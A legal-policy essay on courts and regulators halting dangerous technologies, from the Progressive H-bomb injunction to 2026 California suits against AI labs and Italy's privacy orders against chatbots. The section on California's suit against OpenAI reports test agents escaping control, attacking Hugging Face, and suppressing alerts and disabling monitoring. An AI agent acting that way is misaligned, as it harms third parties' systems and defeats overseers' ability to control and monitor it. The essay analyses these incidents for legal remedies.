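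The government sued the next day and got its order the day after. Judge Robert Warren postponed the preliminary injunction hearing until 26 March at the request of both sides. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that had not previously been public. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think anyone could build one in a basement.

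Warren then compared the two possible mistakes, seven years before Posner expressed the comparison as a formula. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Only the first mistake could be repaired, by a later judge or legislature. Warren relied on this "disparity of risk" to justify what he believed was the first injunction of its kind against a publication in American history.

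He offered the parties a last chance to settle through a panel of mediators. When the offer failed, he issued the injunction. The court's findings are dated 28 March.

Warren never estimated the probability that publication would lead to a nuclear war, and it must have been small. This was less of an obstacle for the government than for Wagner, for three reasons. Congress had already prohibited the disclosure of such data and authorised injunctions to prevent it. The secretaries of state and defence swore that publication would increase the risk of proliferation, and the physicist Hans Bethe confirmed that the article described the essential design. Warren also thought the order did the magazine relatively little harm, because it could still publish the rest of the article and argue against government secrecy.

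But the injunction bound only the magazine, its staff and those acting with them. Other people worked out and published similar information later that year, and the government gave up the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeals on 1 October, so no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The article appeared in November, as Parker (2009) notes in *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

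A court trying to stop the publication of a dangerous model's weights would have the same problem once independent developers could produce an equivalent model. Warren had anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that other countries might eventually build the bomb anyway, but thought that "time itself may be very important". His order delayed the magazine by nearly eight months, but no one can know whether it delayed any country's weapons programme.

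### Judging the experts without judging the science

Warren had considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided it would only give him more opinions. Johnson thinks the usual methods of handling experts would fail just as badly in a suit over the collider. American judges ask, among other things, whether an expert's theory can be tested, but a test confirming that the collider will destroy the Earth would itself destroy the Earth. Judges can also discount biased witnesses, but in this dispute the experts on both sides had a personal stake, since one side feared losing their livelihoods and the other feared being killed. The central safety paper was so technical that a CERN physicist doubted whether even well-educated colleagues from other fields could follow it.

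Johnson proposes that judges examine how reliable the safety assessment is, without trying to redo the physics. A judge would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes in applying it, whether the people involved had been credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence had affected their conclusions.

For an AI model, that could mean asking whether the developer's safety tests had missed problems in earlier models and whether outsiders had repeated the tests. The judge could also ask who paid the evaluators and what managers did when employees raised concerns. Much of the evidence would be emails, contracts and drafts, which judges are used to reading.

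*Heckler* suggests that judges can do this. Wright didn't need to understand bacterial genetics to see that the NIH had copied its answer about dispersal from the applicants. But he was enforcing a statute that required a review, and he concluded only that the review was inadequate. Johnson would have judges use similar evidence to decide whether to stop the activity itself. The evidence supports that decision much less well, because a machine may be perfectly safe even if its safety assessment was careless. The collider has operated for years without any sign of the disasters that Wagner feared, though CERN's assessment would still have been just as open to a charge of bias.

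The best argument for Johnson's approach is that a possible flaw in a risk assessment can matter more than the probability it gives. Suppose a developer's experts put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but the judge finds a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis is badly wrong. Suppose also that, if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, which is a thousand times the experts' figure and enough to change the result in the table above. The weakness of this argument is that it has to assume the chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong. Evidence of bias or haste can show that the experts' figure is unreliable, but it doesn't give the judge another figure to use in its place.

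Questions of reliability are also hard to separate from questions of science. Researchers who revise a safety argument several times may be legitimately correcting mistakes, or looking for any argument that reaches the answer they want. A judge would often need to understand the argument to tell which. After reading the affidavits in the *Progressive* case, Warren concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions". There may also be too little time to investigate, because a preliminary injunction hearing can take place within ten days of the defendant receiving notice, while examining a company's internal records can take months.

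The other objection is that there would be no end to such suits. Somebody can describe a route to catastrophe for almost any new technology, and opponents who lose in one court can find new plaintiffs and try another. If 20 judges decide independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly halting a safe project, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Appeals would correct some of those mistakes, but MacKinnon complained that the delay does damage even when the opponents eventually lose.

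Judges could limit the problem by requiring plaintiffs to show a plausible mechanism that qualified specialists take seriously and a specific fault in the defendant's safety work. They could also keep Hd small by ordering a short pause for an independent review and deciding later whether to order a longer halt. These limits would stop many weak suits, but they would also block a correct warning from someone whom the specialists did not yet believe, which is a serious drawback when a mistake could be irreversible.

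Johnson says courts rarely forbid carelessness in advance because regulators and the police usually deal with it first. If an international agency set binding safety standards for particle accelerators, he says, it would be easy to get an injunction against a laboratory that broke them. The government had a similar rule to rely on in the *Progressive* case, because Congress had decided decades earlier that bomb designs were too dangerous to disclose. If a legislature set a comparable limit for AI models, a judge would mainly have to decide whether a developer had crossed it, and could avoid estimating the probability of human extinction.

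## The 2026 California suits against frontier AI companies

California has set no such limit for AI, so the plaintiffs who sued in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026 relied instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of almost any other law counts as "unlawful", so a plaintiff can base a claim on a public nuisance, for example. Under this law, a judge can forbid the practice and order the company to return money it took, but cannot award damages.

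### A request to freeze AI development

On 12 November four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors; developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence; and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with health or property that affects a considerable number of people.

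The nonprofits want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best one on the day they sued, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want the companies to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Neither request would take existing models off the market.

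The nonprofits' evidence consists of a list of incidents, including unauthorised access to databases, attacks on government websites and a false report to the Philadelphia police, and statements by the companies' own leaders. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". The nonprofits also quote a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably end the world but that "great companies" would be created in the meantime.

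These quotations prove little about any particular model. Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole, while a judge has to decide what Anthropic's next model might do. Altman's remark is 11 years old. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the evidence that AI systems have got around safety controls, which it calls credible, and the existential claims, which it calls speculative.

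Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). None had filed an answer by the next day. They may point to the White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. But the accord would do little to reassure a judge, because it has no mandatory timetable or penalty.

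### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a narrower case against OpenAI alone. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and relies on a section of the Civil Code that lets authorised public officers end public nuisances. His main evidence is that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

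About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, carrying out about 17,600 actions, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could break into networks, deliberately removed their safeguards for testing, and then put them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. According to the complaint, in May and June the agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public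 software library, and made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Foreseeability matters because a judge would have little reason to restrict OpenAI's future tests over an attack nobody could have predicted. If OpenAI had weeks of warning, the judge can treat the attack as the result of working practices that are likely to cause more attacks.

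Bonta also argues that OpenAI deceived customers and the public. He says the company assured them that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that it was not even following its own internal policies. A judge could decide this claim by comparing OpenAI's public statements with its records, without forecasting what a future model might do. Of the claims in the two suits, this one most resembles an ordinary consumer-protection case.

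Bonta wants the court to end the nuisance and make OpenAI change its practices. He also asks for restitution or the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Even if a judge counted all 17,600 actions against Hugging Face as violations, the penalty would be $44 million. A company of OpenAI's size could easily pay that, and the injunction would affect it far more.

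OpenAI has not denied that the attack happened. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The first reply is weak, because a nuisance does not become lawful when competitors create one too. The second is better, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and a company that has fixed a problem can argue that there is nothing left to forbid. Bonta answers that the problem continues, citing OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts and heavily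 redacted messages. If OpenAI will not describe the 80 or more incidents in detail, it will struggle to persuade a judge that it has dealt with their causes.

### Who may sue, and over what loss

Bonta can sue under the Unfair Competition Law simply because he is the attorney general. Almost anyone could sue under it until 2004, when California's voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice.

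The nonprofits say they lost money by diverting resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a claim of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), where the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy. But an organisation must have spent the resources on countering the practice itself, not on preparing the lawsuit, and it cannot count resources it would have spent anyway.

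The Irreplaceable Education Fund seems to have the best claim, since it says it moved resources away from unrelated work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so the companies will argue that it diverted nothing. They will also ask which practice caused which expense. Hours spent helping people after a break-in by an AI agent are easy to connect to that break-in, but it is much harder to show that Google's pursuit of superintelligence has cost a charity anything yet.

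The nuisance argument faces a separate obstacle, because a private plaintiff can ordinarily sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. Extinction would harm everyone in the same way. The nonprofits may avoid this rule by presenting the nuisance as an unlawful business practice, but the companies will probably argue that the rule still applies when the claim is relabelled.

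Even so, the nonprofits have a stronger case than the plaintiffs who tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, because California's courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing and some of the harm the nonprofits describe has already occurred.

### The test for an order before trial

By 5 December there were no reports that Bonta or the nonprofits had asked for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, or that the court had set a hearing on one. Until a judge grants such an order, the companies can carry on as before, possibly for a long time. Santa Clara County began a public-nuisance suit over lead paint in 2000, and the manufacturers did not settle until 2019.

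A plaintiff who wanted a faster result could apply for a temporary restraining order (TRO) after notifying the other side by 10am on the previous court day. If the judge granted it, the court would have to hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. Florida's attorney general did not seek a TRO in his case against OpenAI, and his motion for a temporary injunction was still pending in mid-November.

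California judges deciding on a preliminary injunction consider how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and compare the harm the plaintiff would probably suffer without the order with the harm the order would do to the defendant. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other, so the test is more flexible than the federal one in *Winter*. But the plaintiff must have at least some chance of winning.

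The nonprofits would struggle on both points. No statute prohibits developing superintelligence, and a 2025 California law on frontier AI requires safety disclosures but does not ban development. The companies can argue that the legislature considered the issue and chose not to impose a freeze. Judges may also decline to hear an unfair-competition case that would require them to settle complicated economic policy, as a request to halt five companies' research would. When the court compares harms, the companies could show enormous and immediate losses. The nonprofits, unlike the state, would have to post a bond to cover such losses.

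Their claim about systems that hack other people's computers is much stronger, because hacking is already a crime and the incidents are recent. A judge who accepted it would probably order the companies to contain their agents, not to stop building better models.

Public authorities face an easier test. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to enforce its zoning rules against a company that disposed of hazardous waste. The California Supreme Court held that if a statute or ordinance specifically provides for injunctions, and the government shows it will probably win, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The judge then compares the actual harm on each side.

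Bonta can rely on this presumption because the Unfair Competition Law authorises injunctions. OpenAI would reply that the presumption makes sense only where lawmakers have already decided that a particular activity is harmful, as the county had with its zoning rules, and that lawmakers made no such decision about testing AI agents when they prohibited "unfair" practices. That objection is reasonable against the nuisance claim but weaker against the deception claim, because the statute addresses deception directly.

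The presumption also gives Bonta a reason to request a narrow order. If he asked the court to halt all of OpenAI's training, the company could easily show grave harm and the presumption would disappear. OpenAI would find it much harder to show such harm from an order barring it from testing hacking agents on machines that can reach the internet, since it announced in August that it was itself restricting internet access.

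A case against Uber and Lyft suggests how long this might take. California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued the two companies in the same court on 5 May 2020, alleging that they wrongly treated their drivers as contractors. The judge granted a preliminary injunction on 10 August, 97 days later. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, then upheld it in October. In November voters passed a ballot measure that largely exempted the companies from the law. Although the attorney general won in both courts, the injunction never changed how any driver worked. A labour statute also specifically authorised an injunction against such misclassification, an advantage that Bonta lacks.

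The wording of an injunction can determine whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires the defendant to do something new, but not one that only forbids something. OpenAI could probably suspend an order to "install better monitoring" just by appealing. An order not to run certain tests without that monitoring would be more likely to stay in force, though judges consider an order's effect as well as its wording.

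### The companies and people an order would bind

OpenAI would have trouble disputing the court's power over it, since the Florida Attorney General says both entities that Bonta named have their principal place of business in San Francisco. Google, Meta and Anthropic are also headquartered in California. As under the federal rule, an injunction would also bind the companies' staff and anyone who knowingly helped them evade it. Florida went further and asked for an order against Altman personally, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported. Naming an executive removes any argument about whether the order still applies to him if he leaves the company.

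It is uncertain how far a California injunction would reach at Google, because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. If a California judge ordered Google to stop a project and researchers in London continued it, they would probably be acting in concert with Google. The judge could punish Google in California, but would need help from British courts to act against the researchers.

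The freeze would not apply to developers the nonprofits did not sue, including the Chinese makers of Kimi and any American company outside the five. This is a serious objection, because the defendants would have to pause while their rivals caught up, and the world might get the same dangerous models a little later from companies with weaker safeguards. The nonprofits could answer that a delay is still worth having if the danger is as great as Amodei and Musk have said. Bonta's suit mostly avoids the problem, because requiring OpenAI to contain its agents properly would protect the public from those agents whatever anyone else is building.

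### How could a judge police a ban on development?

The freeze depends on comparing each new system with the company's best one on 12 November, but capability is not a single quantity. A new model might write better code than the old one but give worse medical advice. A company can also make an existing model more capable without any training by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

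It is also unclear which system would be the baseline. Bonta alleges that the models OpenAI is now developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. If those unreleased models count, the order would allow OpenAI to release them. If only public models count, OpenAI might already have been in breach on the day the order took effect.

A company could also break the ban before anyone knew, because developers cannot be sure how capable a model is until they have trained and tested it. A judge would do better to forbid something that people can check in advance, such as any training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power. Cloud bills, electricity use and job logs would show whether the company had obeyed. However, the limit would gradually become less effective as better methods let developers train more capable models with the same computing power.

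The ban on AI-run research needs a definition of "autonomously". If an agent designs an experiment and an engineer approves it with one click, the company will say a person was in charge. The judge could require a named employee to approve each training run and write down the reasons, though employees could still approve runs without reading the plans.

In suits filed on 14 October, eight other states seek an even vaguer order, which would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). There is no agreed test for such alignment, so OpenAI could not tell in advance whether it was complying.

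Bonta's order would be easier to write, partly because it could draw on promises OpenAI made in August. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the company promised more isolated test environments, restricted internet access, tighter control of model weights and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. A judge could make those promises binding, add a deadline for reporting any loss of control, and appoint experts to inspect the logs. The 2002 judgment in the federal antitrust case against Microsoft set a precedent by creating a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code.

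After Florida filed its motion in September, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could decide for itself when the new safeguards were good enough. A binding order would limit that discretion.

Anyone who intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that kept a forbidden training run going for a year might owe about $2.2 million, far less than the run would cost. A judge can impose a stronger sanction by holding executives in contempt and jailing them for up to five days as punishment, or for as long as they refuse to do something that the order requires and that they are able to do.

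## Italy's emergency data-protection orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, used an emergency order to get OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy within about two days. It did this without going to court, whereas a Californian judge could take months to decide whether to restrain the company. The Garante has since used the same power against companies in China and the British Virgin Islands, which had much less reason to obey.

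### A ban on processing

The power to issue these orders comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national data-protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing means doing almost anything with personal data, such as collecting, storing or analysing it. A chatbot company processes personal data whenever it keeps a customer's account details or receives a message in which someone describes their illness or their neighbour. It can hardly serve people in Italy if it is banned from processing their data.

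The Garante can make such an order effective as soon as the company receives it. Unlike an American plaintiff, it does not first have to persuade a judge that irreparable harm is likely. The company can appeal to an ordinary court within 30 days, or 60 if it is based abroad.

A four-member board runs the Garante, but in urgent cases its president can act alone. The order lapses unless the full board confirms it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023).

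The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people inside it. A company that defies a ban risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and Italian law adds a criminal penalty.

The Garante first used this power against a chatbot in February 2023, when it ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind the "virtual friend" app Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It was mainly concerned that Replika had no real age check and could give unsuitable replies to children and emotionally fragile adults. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

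### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' data, including parts of their chat histories, to other users. The Garante opened an urgent investigation, and on 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an order against OpenAI on his own authority. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds:

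- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum of 13.

The order gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply. But the company blocked users in Italy almost at once, by Saturday 1 April.

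Commentators disagreed about whether the Garante's order banned ChatGPT. The jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, argued that the Garante had limited data processing and not blocked the service. Il Foglio replied, in effect, that people in Italy could no longer use it. Azzollini was right about the order's wording, but OpenAI had no practical way to answer Italian users without processing their data.

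OpenAI could limit the shutdown to Italy because the order protected people there and the company could block connections from the country. Anthropic didn't have that option in June 2026, when Lutnick's letter made access depend on each user's nationality.

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April, and its executives met the board by video on 5 April. The board ratified Stanzione's order on 8 April. On 11 April, the board set nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

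Those seven required OpenAI to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and to show it to Italian users. OpenAI had to let people object to that use and have false statements about them corrected or, failing that, their data erased. It also had to ask Italian users their age, and stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. The last two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and produce a plan for verifying ages by 31 May.

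ChatGPT returned on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training.

Less than two weeks after the order, OpenAI had a public list of nine conditions to meet, whereas Anthropic never received an equivalent list from the US government. But none of them required OpenAI to retrain the model or make it safer. The Garante had objected to how OpenAI trained its models, yet it accepted better notices and a right to object, probably because nobody could easily remove one country's data from a finished model. A regulator worried about what a model could do would have gained little beyond a four-week pause.

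### The annulled fine

The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back in Italy. On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. Its grounds included OpenAI's failure to report the March 2023 leak to it and to carry out the media campaign it had demanded in April 2023 as one of the nine conditions.

OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma, the city's ordinary court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

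Colla ruled that the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose only EU base is in one country answers mainly to that country's authority, even for conduct that affects people across the EU. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own territory. It set up an Irish subsidiary six days before Stanzione's order, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU base. Twenty days before that recognition, the Garante had begun the proceedings that led to the fine.

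The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before the Irish authority took over. Colla disagreed, relying largely on a 2019 opinion from the board that coordinates Europe's data-protection authorities. She held that if a company acquires an EU base before the final decision, the case must move to the authority there. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

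The ruling did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga noted in comments reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Colla also did not rule on the emergency order of March 2023, which OpenAI had not challenged in that case.

Her reasoning does make that order harder to repeat. The Garante would now normally have to leave OpenAI to the Irish authority. Colla mentioned an exception in Article 66, which lets a national authority act when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. But these measures last at most three months and apply only in that authority's country. The Garante is freest to act against companies with no base in the EU, but it also has the fewest ways to make them comply.

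### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gained millions of downloads within a few days in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies that ran it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to reply, according to QuotidianoPiù (2025).

The companies behind DeepSeek replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store* (2025) reported that the app had disappeared from both stores that day.

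On 30 January the Garante's staff confirmed that the app was gone but found that registered users could still use DeepSeek through its website. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the board concluded that the companies were offering a service to people in Italy and ordered them to stop processing those people's data immediately. It found, among other breaches, that the companies had not answered its main questions, had appointed no representative in the EU, and kept users' data in China without the required safeguards. All four board members took part this time, so Stanzione did not have to act alone.

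The Garante issued a binding order two days after its first request for information. But the most visible change, the removal of the DeepSeek app, came before the order. The companies may have withdrawn the app because of the request, or to support their claim that they were not operating in Italy.

The order probably had little effect on the website. In April 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the same two companies for allegedly failing to warn users adequately that the chatbot could give false answers. It closed the case on 16 December after DeepSeek offered commitments to improve that information, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The competition authority would have had little reason to seek better warnings if people in Italy could no longer reach the chatbot.

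The consumer case took eight and a half months, but it led to an agreement with DeepSeek, which had told the Garante that EU law did not apply to it. Improving its warnings was a small change for DeepSeek, while obeying the Garante would have meant giving up its Italian users.

The order also had no effect on DeepSeek's open weights. *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, published by datenschutz notizen, notes that anyone could freely use and modify DeepSeek's model and code. An Italian business could lawfully download the model and run it on its own computers, though it would then be responsible for any personal data it processed. Running the model locally would solve the privacy problem, since no data would go to China, but if the model itself had been dangerous, the order would not have stopped anyone from using a downloaded copy.

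The Garante was the first Western authority to ban DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of whether such measures slowed the chatbot's global spread. The study's subtitle, "Regulatory Storm, Global Surge", suggests that they did not. Italy's order covered only people in Italy, so it could hardly have slowed global spread on its own.

### An operator in the British Virgin Islands

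Clothoff is a website that turns photographs of real people into fake nude images. The company behind it, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., is based in the British Virgin Islands. The Garante sent it a request for information on 6 August 2025 and ordered it on 1 October to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) summarises the findings that the company did not effectively keep children off the site or stop users from uploading pictures of them. It had no proper safeguards for the people in the photographs, and the "Fake" label on the results was so faint that users could easily remove it.

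Privacy law suits this case well because making the image is itself a misuse of someone's personal data, but it is hard to enforce. The Garante took eight weeks between its first request and its order, compared with two days in DeepSeek's case, and a company with no known staff or property in Italy could ignore the order.

On 18 December the Garante tried a different approach with Garante Privacy's *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2025), a formal warning to people who use deepfake services, which produce realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported that the authority again singled out Clothoff, along with Grok and ChatGPT, which suggests that the Garante still expected people in Italy to be able to use Clothoff. Users in Italy are easier to punish than an offshore company, but the Garante has to find them one at a time. The authorities would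 need internet providers to block the site to cut it off without its operator's help.

### What the ChatGPT ban did to programmers

Even when a company obeys an order, its users may try to get around the block. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, studied such attempts after the ChatGPT ban, as well as the ban's effect on programmers' work.

An early version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, from April 2023, contains the study's best-known figure, a fall of about 50% in Italian developers' output in the first two working days after the ban. The study compared about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The fall was only in software releases, finished versions offered for download, and only among users who listed an employer or other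 organisation. On an average day about 2.4% of those users published a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people and added Spain to the comparison countries. They compared the four working days from 3 April with the same four days of the previous week, and checked whether Italian programmers' activity had changed differently from that of programmers elsewhere.

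They found no significant change in Italians' overall output, though Italians became somewhat less likely to close "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks). Less experienced users, meaning those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Project owners also accepted a higher share of these users' proposed changes.

The evidence for the improvement in quality is stronger than the evidence for the increase in quantity, which was no longer significant at the usual 5% level after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes. They suggest that beginners had been losing time on code from ChatGPT without recognising that it was faulty, but admit that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

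Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were evading the ban. The easiest way was to use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. They used data from other EU countries to estimate the level of Google searches about VPNs in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, searches were 52.2 points above that estimate, on a scale where 100 is the country's peak for the period. Over the whole week, they averaged 20.6 points above it.

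Searches show interest rather than use, so the economists also examined Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations. The number of Italians connecting through Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9.4% over the week, while the number using ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

So the ban kept out people who were content to wait or whose employers forbade VPNs, but it was much less effective against anyone determined to get in. That may be acceptable for a privacy order, since most people's data is still protected, but it would be a serious flaw in an order meant to keep a dangerous tool from criminals, who are the users most likely to look for a way around it.

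The productivity results are a poor guide to how much harm a shutdown would do now. They cover four days when ChatGPT was four months old, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Companies in 2026 use AI agents for far more of their programming. Even in 2023, investors seem to have thought the ban mattered. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a separate study of Italian companies' share prices that concluded the ban had hurt businesses.

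### Was privacy law the wrong tool?

Critics doubted from the start that a data-protection authority should be switching off chatbots. Antonio (2023), a contributor to a mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic University of Turin, objected that Stanzione's order did not explain why the matter was urgent, and guessed that the real reason was the leak of 20 March. The leak could have justified a quick order, but most of the published grounds concerned practices that had gone on since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. Stanzione could have answered the objection by explaining briefly why a normal hearing would have come too late.

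More fundamentally, privacy law addresses only some of the harm AI can do. A company could publish excellent privacy notices, check every user's age and still offer a model that helps people break into power stations. The Garante would have no good reason to stop it under Article 58(2)(f). A harmless chatbot can also go offline over a missing privacy notice.

Il Foglio replied that Europe already had a law regulating AI, the GDPR. This is persuasive for harms that involve personal data, such as Clothoff's images or false statements about real people. For other dangers, the better defence of using the GDPR is practical. In March 2023 the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and no other European regulator could stop a chatbot within days. The Garante also only had to identify rules that OpenAI appeared to be breaking, whereas an American judge might have to estimate the probability of a disaster.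 There were many such rules, because almost every public chatbot handles personal data.

That defence works for a short halt by a known company with a business to protect, but it is much weaker for a long one. The Garante had promised to let ChatGPT return once OpenAI met the conditions on notices, objections and age checks, whatever anyone thought of the model. If officials had then kept the ban because they privately feared the model's abilities, OpenAI could have argued in court that it had fixed every breach named in the order, and it would probably have won.

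## Reactors, airliners and robotaxis: licences suspended with immediate effect

Italy's Garante had to justify its chatbot bans as remedies for breaches of privacy law, but a regulator that licenses a dangerous activity can act on the danger itself. In the United States, operating a nuclear reactor or an airline requires the government's permission, which the agency that granted it can suspend. In urgent cases the agency issues an immediately effective order, which binds the licensee before any hearing takes place.

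### Why the hearing can come later

The US Constitution normally entitles licence holders to a hearing before the government takes their licence away. The Supreme Court allows an exception when waiting would be dangerous, but it expects the hearing to follow soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The justices accepted that the officials could act before a full hearing. They still ruled for the trainer because state law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

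Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must usually warn a licensee in writing and give it a chance to comply before suspending its licence. The agency can skip these steps if the breach was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

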